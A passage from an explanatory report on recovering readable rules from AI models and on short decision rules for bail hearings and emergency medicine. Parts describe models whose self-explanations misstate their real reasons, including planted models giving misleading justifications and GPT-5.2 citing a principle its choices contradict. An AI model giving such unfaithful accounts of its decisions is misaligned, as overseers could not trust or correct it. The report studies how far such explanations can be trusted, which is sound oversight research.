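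Most of the tools for looking inside the network gave no measurable improvement over the ten answers alone. RelP and the simpler gradient method improved on them by about 3 to 6 points. With three answers instead of ten, RelP's lead over answers alone grew to about 10 points where explanations were absent or misleading.

The tree's size mattered much more than the method. Without explanation training, accuracy with RelP was 96.6% on trees one question deep, 90.4% at two, 70.9% at three and 60.8% at four. Ten answers are too few for the largest trees, even for an investigator who already knows all 15 questions and needs only the decisions at the 16 endings. If the endings are equally likely, ten random cases reach seven or eight of them on average, so about 48% of new cases will fall into an ending the investigator has seen. Guessing the rest gives about 74% accuracy. Investigators who also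 had to find the questions reached 57% to 61%.

RelP-based rules were better at identifying some of the relevant fields than at reconstructing the whole tree. On four-question trees, 81% of the fields they named were in the planted tree, but they named only 46% of the tree's fields. A partial list like this could help an auditor check whether a model relies on a particular field, such as whether logging is on, but nobody could use it to reproduce the model's decisions.

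RelP probably did better than the other tools because its scores reflect whether a field affects the decision. Many of the other tools' scores mostly reflect which field it is or what the text is about. For a model that buys any used car, RelP scored the car's condition highest, although price, which had no effect on the decision, scored nearly as high. One autoencoder method also highlighted "BMW brand" for the same car because the text mentioned a BMW. An AI coding agent later spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the procedure and improved on RelP by only one or two points.

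### What the explanations added

Truthful explanations helped most, raising accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. Accuracy stayed well below 100%, partly because each explanation covers only the path for one case, and ten cases cannot cover every path in a large tree. The researchers also cut each explanation off after ten tokens (words or word fragments).

In the misleading group, each model's decisions followed one tree, while its explanations came from another that used none of the same fields. For example, a model whose decisions depended only on logging might give enabled tool access as its reason for agreeing. Investigators who read these explanations scored 73.1%, compared with 75.0% for those who saw only the answers. That drop is within the margin of error, but the rules they wrote also identified the right fields less accurately, with an F1 score of 56.2% instead of 64.2%. The explanations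 probably did less harm because GPT-5.1 could check them against the real answers, which an overseer who had only the explanations could not do.

### What a planted tree can show about an ordinary model

Planting a decision tree in a model guarantees that a short, exact rule exists and that the input names every field the rule needs. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that language models store their policies as trees. An ordinary model's decision might depend on dozens of weak cues, or on a tone that has no agreed name, and then every short rule will be wrong for some inputs. A method could therefore do perfectly on Pando and still fail to find a usable rule for an ordinary model.

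The researchers argue that the failures are more informative, because methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This argument is fair for tools that look inside networks but weaker for recovering rules in general, because the investigators had only ten answers and could not choose the cases. Someone auditing a deployed model can often submit thousands of inputs, changing one field at a time, and would soon learn which of ten fields matter. Open text, however, has no complete list of fields to change.

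### Can a model's own account predict its decisions?

Starting in 2023, researchers tested models' explanations by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the explanation mentioned that the model had used it. Such hints influence newer models less often, so recent studies measure how well an explanation predicts the model's other decisions.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random weights for five attributes. One character, for example, weighed attributes such as ceiling height and floor area when choosing between condos. The models saw examples of choices but never the weights. When the researchers later asked for the weights, the models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is perfect agreement.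 Training on examples of correct reports raised both correlations to about 0.75. It also improved GPT-4o's reports about preferences the researchers had not trained into it, from 0.46 to 0.71.

A researcher could round such weights into a points score for people to use. But the correlation between the reported weights and the real ones is 0.54, so the reported weights explain only about 29% of the variation in the real ones (0.54² ≈ 0.29). The study also did not test how well a score built from the reported weights would predict choices.

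Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested prediction directly on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then guessed the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

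gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models. They also varied by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes cases and 6% for moral dilemmas.

Most of this benefit came from reasoning that another competent model could supply. When the researchers replaced leading models' explanations with ones written by unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gains fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders cannot see, but *From Plausible to Actionable* describes genuine introspection as unlikely.

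Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. An overseer who had written "does not intervene when the numbers are equal" on a card would have predicted the second decision incorrectly.

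The predictors in that study were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variant, first without and then with its explanation. The test covered 50 questions with seven variants each. Explanations improved the accuracy of people and of two language-model judges. The weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15. These gains may be inflated because the judges could decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one set of variants, worse than a coin flip, which suggests that declining counted as an error.

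Both studies support using explanations to predict closely related cases. But the predictors read a new explanation for each case, whereas a person working from a card would have to apply one fixed rule to every case.

### Putting a distilled tree into words

An overseer who distrusts an agent's own account can start from its recorded behavior. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distil an agent into a decision tree using DAgger, find the path that leads to a particular action, and have a language model turn that path into an explanation. The method applies to any agent with structured inputs. Their main test used a simulated disaster site with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims.

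A sample path for the engineer contains 32 conditions, most of which are about rooms the engineer is not in or rooms without rubble. A human expert wrote the accompanying explanation as an example for the language model. It states only that the engineer is moving east, probably to clear rubble two rooms away. This is much easier to read, but it leaves out nearly all the conditions and adds a purpose that is not in the tree. A reader could not use it to work out what the engineer would do in a different situation.

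The tree nevertheless kept the language model from assuming the obvious purpose. The researchers tested GPT-4 on agents that explored every room before helping anyone, in situations where a rescue-first agent would have made the same move. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of 20 cases when it had the path through the tree. Without the path it never did, because it assumed that the agents were trying to rescue people. The path was less useful when an agent was about to complete a task, since it gave little information about what the agent would do next. For rescue-first agents at that point, GPT-4 correctly predicted the next action only 40% of the time with the path, compared with 75% when it had examples of past behavior instead.

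Participants in a 29-person study, mostly students, predicted an agent's next move better with these explanations than with no explanation or with a plain list of the path's conditions. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people reading a human expert's explanations.

Both the tree and the language model can introduce errors. The trees matched the agents' actions in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the task, and the system gives an explanation only when tree and agent agree. The overseer therefore gets no explanation when they disagree, and in cross-check use those would be the cases to investigate. The language model invented facts less often when it had the path, but participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts.

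### Making a recovered rule usable in a hurry

A person in a hurry needs questions about things they can observe. "Is the car used?" has a clear answer, but two people might disagree about whether a request contains "distressing imagery" or is a "genuine inquiry". In the study by Gajcin and colleagues, a program judged whether each concept was present, so the fidelity scores do not measure how well the rules would work if a person made those judgments. To measure that, researchers would have to ask several people the rule's questions about the same requests and compare the resulting decisions with the filter's.

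The rule also needs to be short. At 98% accuracy per question, the rate assumed in the first section, a person would get through the engineer's 32 conditions without a mistake only about 52% of the time. Zhong and colleagues' investigators recovered only short rules well.

Finally, the rule should include the range of inputs on which it was tested. On one collection of requests, the extracted rules matched a filter 83% of the time. When researchers surrounded the requests with unrelated text, the filter's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. Since the two had been almost equally accurate before, the rules could now have matched the filter at most about 68% of the time. Someone using the rules to predict the filter's decisions would have had no warning of this change.

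For the model that buys used cars, a suitable card could read "used: yes; new: no". Below the rule, it would list the model version and the cars tested (Toyotas and BMWs from 2000 to 2025, priced between $5,000 and $100,000). The card should make clear that the rule is untested outside that range, such as for a motorcycle or a car from 1990.

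## A two-question score for bail decisions

*Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) presents a two-question score for American bail hearings that uses only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates. The score was derived from records of what released defendants went on to do, not distilled from an AI policy. It can still show whether a rule that a judge could apply in seconds performs as well as a complex model trained on the same cases. Some courts have also given judges points scores for years, so there is evidence of what people do when they are free to ignore one.

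At a bail hearing, the judge either releases the defendant on a promise to return or sets bail, a sum of money the defendant must post to go free. Many defendants cannot pay, so they wait for trial in jail. In the jurisdiction that Jung and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court.

### Select, regress and round

The designer first sets two limits: k, the largest number of features in the rule, and M, the largest number of points a feature can add or subtract. The method then has three steps:

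1. **Select.** Add features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a statistical model's fit, until there are k.
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression to those features. This gives each feature a weight, called a coefficient, and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The version used here is regularized, which means that it penalizes large coefficients and shrinks weak ones, sometimes to zero.
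3. **Round.** Rescale the coefficients so that the largest has size M, then round each to the nearest whole number.

The formula for the last step is:

wⱼ = round( M × βⱼ / maxᵢ |βᵢ| )

Here βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, wⱼ is the number of points it gets, and maxᵢ |βᵢ| is the largest coefficient, ignoring signs. Suppose M is 3 and the coefficients are 1.5, 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each by 3/1.5 gives 3, 1.8, −0.8 and 0.4, which round to 3, 2, −1 and 0, so the fourth feature drops out of the rule.

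The arithmetic is easy, but a published rule can still contain mistakes. Jung and colleagues also print a credit-risk score with 14 weights, three of which differ from what the formula gives. For one of them, the coefficient is 1.23 and the largest coefficient is 1.56, so the weight should be 3 × 1.23/1.56 ≈ 2.4, which rounds to 2, but the printed score has 3.

For bail, the method first produced a rule with five features: age, previous missed court dates, type of charge, unstable housing and type of defense attorney. Unstable housing added 3 points, as much as two missed court dates. Jung and colleagues warned that this could harm poorer defendants even if it was statistically accurate. After discussions with the prosecutor's office that supplied the data, they kept only age and missed dates, so people chose the final features and the regression determined only the points.

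### Scoring a defendant

| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 and over | 0 | | |

The judge adds the two numbers and releases the defendant if the total is below 3.5. A 24-year-old with one missed court date has 2 + 2 = 4 points, so the judge sets bail. A 40-year-old with one missed court date has 1 + 2 = 3 points and is released. Among the released defendants in the training data who scored 3, about 20% missed a court date.

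With this threshold, a judge doesn't need to add up points, because the 12 combinations of age and record reduce to three rules: release anyone with no missed dates, anyone with one missed date who is at least 31, and anyone with two or more who is at least 51. The points are useful again if a court wants to change the threshold.

### How much accuracy the short rules lose

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 21 public datasets, for tasks such as detecting heart disease and predicting whether a borrower is a good credit risk. They included only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the listed features, which ruled out image recognition.

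They measured performance by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a rule gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient with heart disease, than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC measures only ranking, so a rule with a high AUC can still make many wrong decisions if its threshold is too high or too low.

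Rules with five features and points between −3 and 3 had an average AUC of 87%. Random forests that used every feature, 20 on average, reached 92%. Logistic regression with every feature did about as well as the short rules, and rounding the coefficients lowered AUC by less than one percentage point. Most of the gap therefore seems to arise because points scores and logistic regressions can't let the effect of one feature depend on another. All the additive models did badly on a dataset of chess endgames, where the value of a piece's position depends on where the other pieces stand.

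A more elaborate method of choosing the points did not improve accuracy. SLIM, the supersparse linear integer model, searches directly for the best whole-number points instead of rounding coefficients. Jung and colleagues ran it for up to six hours per dataset, and it found a provably optimal solution for seven of the 21. SLIM averaged 86% accuracy, as did select, regress and round, and the two were almost equal even on those seven datasets. Select, regress and round takes almost no time and needs only standard statistical software.

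The researchers explain the small loss by treating simplification as random noise added to the full model's scores. Noise changes the order of two cases only if their scores were already close, so a moderate amount leaves most of the ranking intact. If the full model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for positive and negative cases, the result is:

AUC of the short rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ) )

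Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores within each class. If γ is 0.5, an AUC of 90% falls to 85%. Across the 21 datasets, γ averaged only 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 90% to about 88%. The full model here is a logistic regression, so the formula explains why dropping features and rounding lowered performance only slightly, but it doesn't explain the gap between short rules and random forests.

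### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

The bail evaluation used 165,000 cases involving nonviolent offenses from a large American city between 2010 and 2015. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that the two-feature rule would have released 79%, with 13.0% missing a court date. Models that used all 64 available features achieved almost the same combinations of release rate and missed court dates. The score is therefore a plausible fallback when such a model is unavailable, but it is not a guide for auditing one.

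These figures are estimates because nobody knows what a defendant would have done under a different decision. If the judge set bail and the rule recommends release, the records do not show whether the defendant would have come to court after being released. Jung and colleagues used the real outcome wherever judge and rule agreed. Where they disagreed, a statistical model estimated the chance of a missed date from the defendant's recorded characteristics and the decision the rule recommended. Five hypothetical defendants from their paper show the calculation:

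| Rule | Judge | What happened | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Appeared | 0% |
| Bail | Bail | Missed a date | 100% |
| Bail | Release | Missed a date | 70%, estimated for bail |
| Release | Bail | Appeared | 30%, estimated for release |
| Release | Release | Appeared | 0% |

The average of the last column is 40%, which is the estimated rate of missed appearances under the rule.

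This works only if judges' decisions carry no further information about risk once the recorded characteristics are known. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. It fails if, for example, judges set bail based on unrecorded signs that a defendant is likely to flee. The model would then learn mostly from more reliable people and underestimate how many of the others would miss court.

Jung and colleagues checked the assumption in two ways. They first repeated the estimate separately for each judge's cases, and it stayed between about 12% and 14%. Some of these judges had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, so most of the outcomes for their cases were observed rather than estimated.

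They then supposed that judges could see a trait missing from the records. If the trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court, the estimates typically moved by half a percentage point. If it tripled the odds, they moved by about one point. Both changes are larger than the 0.3-point improvement in missed appearances, so that improvement may not be real. The finding that judges could release ten more defendants in every hundred with about the same rate of missed appearances is much more secure.

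The rule probably gained most from consistency. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only half. As a group, judges released young defendants with two or more missed court dates about as often as older defendants with one.

### When leaving out a feature harms one group more

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) showed mathematically that simple rules reduce fairness as well as accuracy. In their model, a decision-maker ranks people by a score and accepts them from the top down. Efficiency is the average quality of the people accepted, where quality is whatever the decision-maker is trying to predict. Equity is the share of accepted people who come from a disadvantaged group. A simple rule treats people with different features as identical and gives each of them the average of their scores.

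The results depend on three conditions:

- Two people with the same features have the same quality, whichever group they belong to.
- The higher the quality, the larger the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people.
- Different sets of people do not have equal average quality by coincidence.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is at least as efficient and equitable at every acceptance rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. Their proof covers decision trees, and a more general version covers any points score that ignores group membership. They also prove that adding group membership to a simple rule makes it more efficient but less equitable, although a decision-maker with full information would gain nothing from knowing the group.

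An invented example shows both results. Suppose 200 defendants have the same bail score, which doesn't account for whether they have reliable transport. Of those with reliable transport, 90% come to court, compared with 60% of those without it.

| Group | Reliable transport | No reliable transport | Share who would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 80 people | 20 people | 84% |
| Disadvantaged | 40 people | 60 people | 72% |

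A judge who can release only 40 of them could choose in several ways:

| Who goes free | Share who appear | Share from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 at random, because the scores are equal | 78% | 50% |
| 40 from the advantaged group | 84% | 0% |
| 40 at random from those with transport | 90% | 33% |
| The 40 disadvantaged people with transport | 90% | 100% |

A judge who cannot see who has transport and cares only about whether people appear in court has a reason to favor the advantaged group, even though group membership does not itself affect appearance. Favoring that group harms the 40 disadvantaged people with transport, who are as reliable as anyone but cannot show it. Releasing those 40 first and treating the other 160 as equal does at least as well as the score on both measures, however many people the judge releases.

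Defenders of simple rules can object that this better rule uses group membership. Adding the missing fact about transport without group membership raises appearances to 90% but cuts the disadvantaged group's share from 50% to 33%. If the groups are racial, a court may be unable to use the better rule, and Jung and colleagues left race out of their own rule for legal and policy reasons. Kleinberg and Mullainathan answer that the groups could also reflect disadvantages that institutions already consider, such as where someone lives or went to school.

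The theorem also guarantees only that a better rule exists. A model trained for accuracy may not be that rule, and the improvement may be small. The second condition is also hard to meet. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which the advantaged group has the higher average quality, yet no alternative beats one particular simple rule on both measures. In practice, the alternative to a short rule may be an unaided judge, who also sorts people into rough categories.

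The theorem matters for audits because a person could read every line of the bail score without learning that it ignores transport, or who that omission affects. Anyone checking for this kind of harm needs data on the features the rule leaves out.

### What judges did when they had a score

A good score improves decisions only if judges use it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive two points-based scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Both predict misconduct nearly as well as a more complex machine-learning model. A written report gives the judge each score on a scale from 1 to 6, the facts behind it, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes.

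Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at the same release rate, since a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct. They too had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, but they did not need to assume that the records contained everything relevant. Because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, lenient judges released the kinds of defendants whom stricter judges detained, and the researchers extrapolated from how those defendants behaved.

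About 90% of judges did worse than the score. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the score alone had chosen the same number of people to release. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% of judges beat the score, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

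These judges could read the score they were overseeing. The city had trained them on the points system, and the report contained the facts they needed to recalculate a score by hand. Most of them still could not tell when a score was wrong. The study had no comparison group with an unreadable score, so it cannot show whether readability helped, but readability was not enough to make most overrides worthwhile.

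Override rates vary by place and over time. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that judges departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. The Intercept (2020) describes a study of Kentucky by the law professor Megan Stevenson. In the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 as judges returned to their earlier habits.

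The wording that accompanies a score can matter as much as the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others, while the method of predicting risk stayed the same. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to judges because it reduces their liability for the result.

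Political pressure can affect compliance too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their compliance returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

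## Clinical decision rules in hospitals and emergency departments

Doctors, like judges, often receive a short rule that they are free to ignore, and medicine has the longest record of how people use such rules. Most clinical decision rules, like the bail score, come from recorded outcomes rather than from an AI model, but they show how well busy people apply a rule and whether it stays accurate outside the place where it was developed.

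### Derivation, validation and impact

Falk and Fahey explain in a guide for clinicians that a rule usually passes through three stages before doctors use it. In the derivation stage, researchers record many possible signs in a group of patients, find out which patients had the condition, and choose the signs that predict it best. In the validation stage, they apply the rule unchanged to new patients. In the impact stage, they give the rule to doctors and measure whether care improves.

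A rule can do well at one stage and fail at the next. Researchers deriving a rule tend to select some signs that predicted well only by luck. If they test 100 signs unrelated to a disease, and each has a 5% chance of looking useful in their sample, about five will look useful. Validation exposes these flukes and shows whether the rule works where patients are different or doctors examine them differently. Even a validated rule can change nothing, because doctors may ignore it or already make the same decisions without it.

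Reilly and Evans (2006), in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice*, found that very few rules had reached the third stage, a formal impact study, without which doctors cannot know whether using a rule helps or harms patients. Some rules come into use even before validation. According to Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, doctors widely used the PECARN rule for children with head injuries before anyone had published a validation study. Morgenstern also could find no sign that anyone had ever validated Ranson's score for pancreatitis, which dates from 1974.

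### The Ottawa Ankle Rules

The Ottawa Ankle Rules have passed through all three stages. Canadian researchers introduced them in 1992 because most people who came to an emergency department with a sprained ankle had an X-ray, although fewer than 15% had a fracture. The doctor orders an ankle X-ray if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Does it hurt when the doctor presses the tip of the outer ankle bone, or the lowest 6 cm of its back edge?
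2. Does it hurt when the doctor presses the same places on the inner ankle bone?
3. Was the patient unable to put weight on the foot right after the injury, and also unable to take four steps in the emergency department?

For a foot X-ray, the third question stays the same, but the doctor instead presses the navicular, a bone on the inner side of the midfoot, and the base of the fifth metatarsal, on the outer edge. Each set of questions is a checklist with a threshold of one. It is also a fast-and-frugal tree, because any "yes" ends the process.

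Suppose a 34-year-old woman twists her ankle. She can't stand on it for the first few minutes, but she can limp four steps in the emergency department. Pressing the inner ankle bone or the tip of the outer one doesn't hurt, but pressing the back edge of the outer one 5 cm above the tip does. Neither place on the foot is tender. She needs an ankle X-ray because of the tender back edge, but not a foot X-ray.

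A doctor who pressed only near the tip of the bone would find no tenderness and send her home, but some fractures emerge 5 or 6 cm up the bone. The two most common mistakes in the largest impact trial were pressing only near the tip and disregarding tenderness of the inner ankle bone.

The wording of the third question can also change the result. The patient can walk in the emergency department, so her answer is no when "and" joins the two halves of the question. *A multifaceted strategy for implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules*, a study of two Australian hospitals, also uses "and". But *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) uses "or", so being unable to stand right after the injury is enough for a yes. With that wording, she would need an X-ray even if no part of her ankle were tender.

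### How many fractures the rules miss

Medical studies usually divide accuracy into sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the rule flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the rule clears. The designers of the ankle rules accepted low specificity in return for high sensitivity because an unnecessary X-ray does much less harm than a missed fracture. The table shows the results for 1,000 hypothetical patients, 15% of whom have a fracture, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 36%, both typical of the pooled studies.

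| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 147 | 544 | 691 |
| No X-ray | 3 | 306 | 309 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The rules spare 309 people an X-ray, and three of those have a fracture.

*Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003) pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients. The rules missed a fracture in 47 of them, which is 0.3% of all patients but about 2% of the fractures if 15% of the patients had one. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 96.4% to 99.6%, depending on the type of study. Specificity varied far more, from 10% to 79% in individual studies. The researchers suspect this is because doctors press with different force and skill, and patients differ in how readily they express pain.

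To calculate how worried a doctor should be about a patient whom the rules clear, Bachmann and colleagues used the negative likelihood ratio:

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The odds of a fracture after a negative result equal the odds before the examination multiplied by the negative likelihood ratio. The pooled ratio for the ankle was 0.08. If 15% of patients have a fracture, the odds before the examination are 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.18, and the odds after a negative result are 0.18 × 0.08 ≈ 0.014, a probability of about 1.4%.

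The ratio varied with how common fractures were among the patients studied. The ratio for the quarter of studies where fractures were rarest implied that 0.7% of cleared patients had a fracture, compared with 3.7% for the quarter where fractures were most common. The researchers assumed in both calculations that 15% of patients had a fracture, so the difference reflects how well the rules worked and not just how many fractures there were to miss.

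Gomes and colleagues pooled 15 studies of adults and found a sensitivity of only 91%, which would mean missing one fracture in 11. But two groups of patients account for 113 of the 130 missed fractures, and without those groups sensitivity is 98%. One set of old records accounts for 2,181 of the 5,001 false alarms, and leaving it out raises specificity from 25% to 37%. The rules therefore usually perform about as well as the older review suggests, but they did much worse in a few places, with a sensitivity of 59% in one.

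The Ottawa Ankle Rules also seem to work for patients they weren't designed for. *Accuracy of Ottawa Ankle Rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*, a review of 12 studies of children, found a sensitivity of 98.5% and estimated that using the rules would reduce X-rays by about a quarter.

### What happened when hospitals introduced them

In the first impact trial, *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital that adopted the rules and rose at a comparison hospital. In *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (1995), Stiell, Wells and colleagues then taught the rules to more than 200 doctors at eight Canadian hospitals. Each hospital received a one-hour lecture, handouts, pocket cards and posters. The researchers compared patients from the year before the teaching with patients from the year after, 12,777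 in all.

The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell at every hospital, and from 82.8% to 60.9% overall. The share who had no X-ray at all rose less, from 8.4% to 21.7%, because some patients still had their foot X-rayed. Patients without a fracture spent 54 minutes in the department if they had no X-ray and 87 minutes if they had one. Worse injuries among the patients who had X-rays may explain part of that difference.

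The doctors interpreted the ankle rules correctly in 97.1% of cases. This is strong evidence that people can apply a short rule at work after brief training, but the figure covers only the 77% of patients for whom doctors filled in the study's form. Doctors who skipped the form may also have applied the rules less carefully.

Still, execution errors caused more of the missed fractures than the rules themselves did. When the researchers telephoned patients who had gone home without an X-ray, they found that seven out of 1,301 had a fracture, and the doctor had applied the rules correctly in only one of those seven cases. All seven patients recovered fully. Fractures were about as common among patients whom doctors had X-rayed and sent home, at three out of 732.

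Doctors also ordered X-rays that the rules didn't call for, in 4.9% of cases. They found six fractures this way, mostly because they had noticed severe swelling. If the 4.9% refers to the 5,003 cases with a form, about one override in 40 found a fracture. Most of the bail judges in the previous section would have done better by following their score, but each of these overrides added only an X-ray, and a few caught fractures the rules had missed. Stiell and colleagues also list patients for whom the rules may be unreliable, including those who are drunk or confused or who have another painful injury, since they may not notice or report pain when the doctor presses the bone.

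Other hospitals had less success with similar teaching. A program in Ontario offered one-hour sessions to staff from 63 hospitals, who rated the sessions and the rules highly. At ten hospitals that received the sessions, the share of ankle patients who had an X-ray went from 73% to 78%, an increase that could be due to chance. At five hospitals that declined the sessions because they were already introducing the rules themselves, the share fell from 75% to 65%. A hospital's commitment to using the rules may have mattered more than the sessions.

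Doctors did not always use the rules they knew, either. JUCM's *Physicians May Not Recall OAR Clinical Criteria For Ankle Injuries* describes a survey of 74 urgent-care and emergency doctors in Riyadh, of whom 95.9% knew the Ottawa Ankle Rules (OAR) but 36.5% applied them consistently.

### Three questions in place of a chart

At the Michigan hospital where the coronary-care tree from the first section originated, doctors had been sending about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% had a heart problem that justified it. Raab and Gigerenzer attribute this to fear of lawsuits. The unit became overcrowded, and the quality of care declined.

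Sending nearly everyone did not even protect the ill patients, because the doctors' choices were slightly worse than chance. Of every 200 patients, 50 were ill. Sending 90% of patients at random would have put five of the ill patients in ordinary beds and 135 healthy people in the unit.

The hospital first gave doctors a chart called the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument. It allocated patients better than the doctors had, but they disliked using a tool they did not understand. Green and Mehr then developed the three-question tree that replaced it. According to Raab and Gigerenzer, the tree missed fewer ill patients and raised fewer false alarms than either the chart or the doctors.

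The comparison covered fewer than 100 patients at one hospital, so it is uncertain whether the tree or the chart is more accurate. If a quarter of 100 patients are ill, missing one more of them lowers sensitivity by four percentage points. *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees* (Heinrich, Woike and colleagues, 2022) makes the weaker claim that the tree is comparable to the chart. Even if the two were equally accurate, the tree had the advantage that doctors were willing to use it. They were still using it years later, and they could adapt it to new groups of patients because they understood its structure.

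### A seizure score optimized by computer

Some bedside rules come from machine learning. In very ill patients, seizures often cause no visible movement and show up only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous monitoring is expensive, so hospitals need to know which patients require it. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, derived the 2HELPS2B score from 5,427 monitoring sessions. They used an algorithm related to SLIM, the method in the previous section that searches directly for the best whole-number points. Their algorithm chooses the items and points together so that each total corresponds to a probability of seizure.

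| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second | 1 |
| Occasional epileptiform discharges (spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Certain repeating or rhythmic patterns on one side of the brain, or repeating patterns on both sides independently | 1 |
| Additional rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

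For a total of s points, the estimated risk of a seizure is:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s))

The risk is 5% for 0 points, 12% for 1, 27% for 2 and 50% for 3. A card can list the risk for each total, so nobody has to calculate it at the bedside. A patient with a previous seizure and occasional epileptiform discharges has 2 points and a 27% risk. Adding the points is easy, but someone trained to read EEGs must first recognize the patterns, and misreading them changes the total.

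*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction* (Struck et al., 2020) validated the score in 2,111 other patients and calculated how long a recording must continue without a seizure before the remaining risk falls below 5%. One hour was enough for patients with 0 points and 12 hours for those with 1 point, while those with 2 or more needed at least 24 hours. Compared with monitoring everyone for a day, this schedule would save 23 hours for each patient with 0 points. That estimate comes from past recordings and assumes that staff follow the schedule.

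### Delirium trees that lost their accuracy

Delirium after surgery is sudden confusion that can lengthen a hospital stay and increases the risk of death. Doctors can reduce the risk of delirium if they know which patients are vulnerable, but many prediction models need more information than staff have time to collect. Heinrich and colleagues therefore built two fast-and-frugal trees from the records of 394 surgical patients aged 65 or over at Charité, a Berlin university hospital. The tree for use before surgery had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 46%. The tree for use after surgery had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 72%, using three questions about the length of anesthesia, the patient's age and other illnesses.

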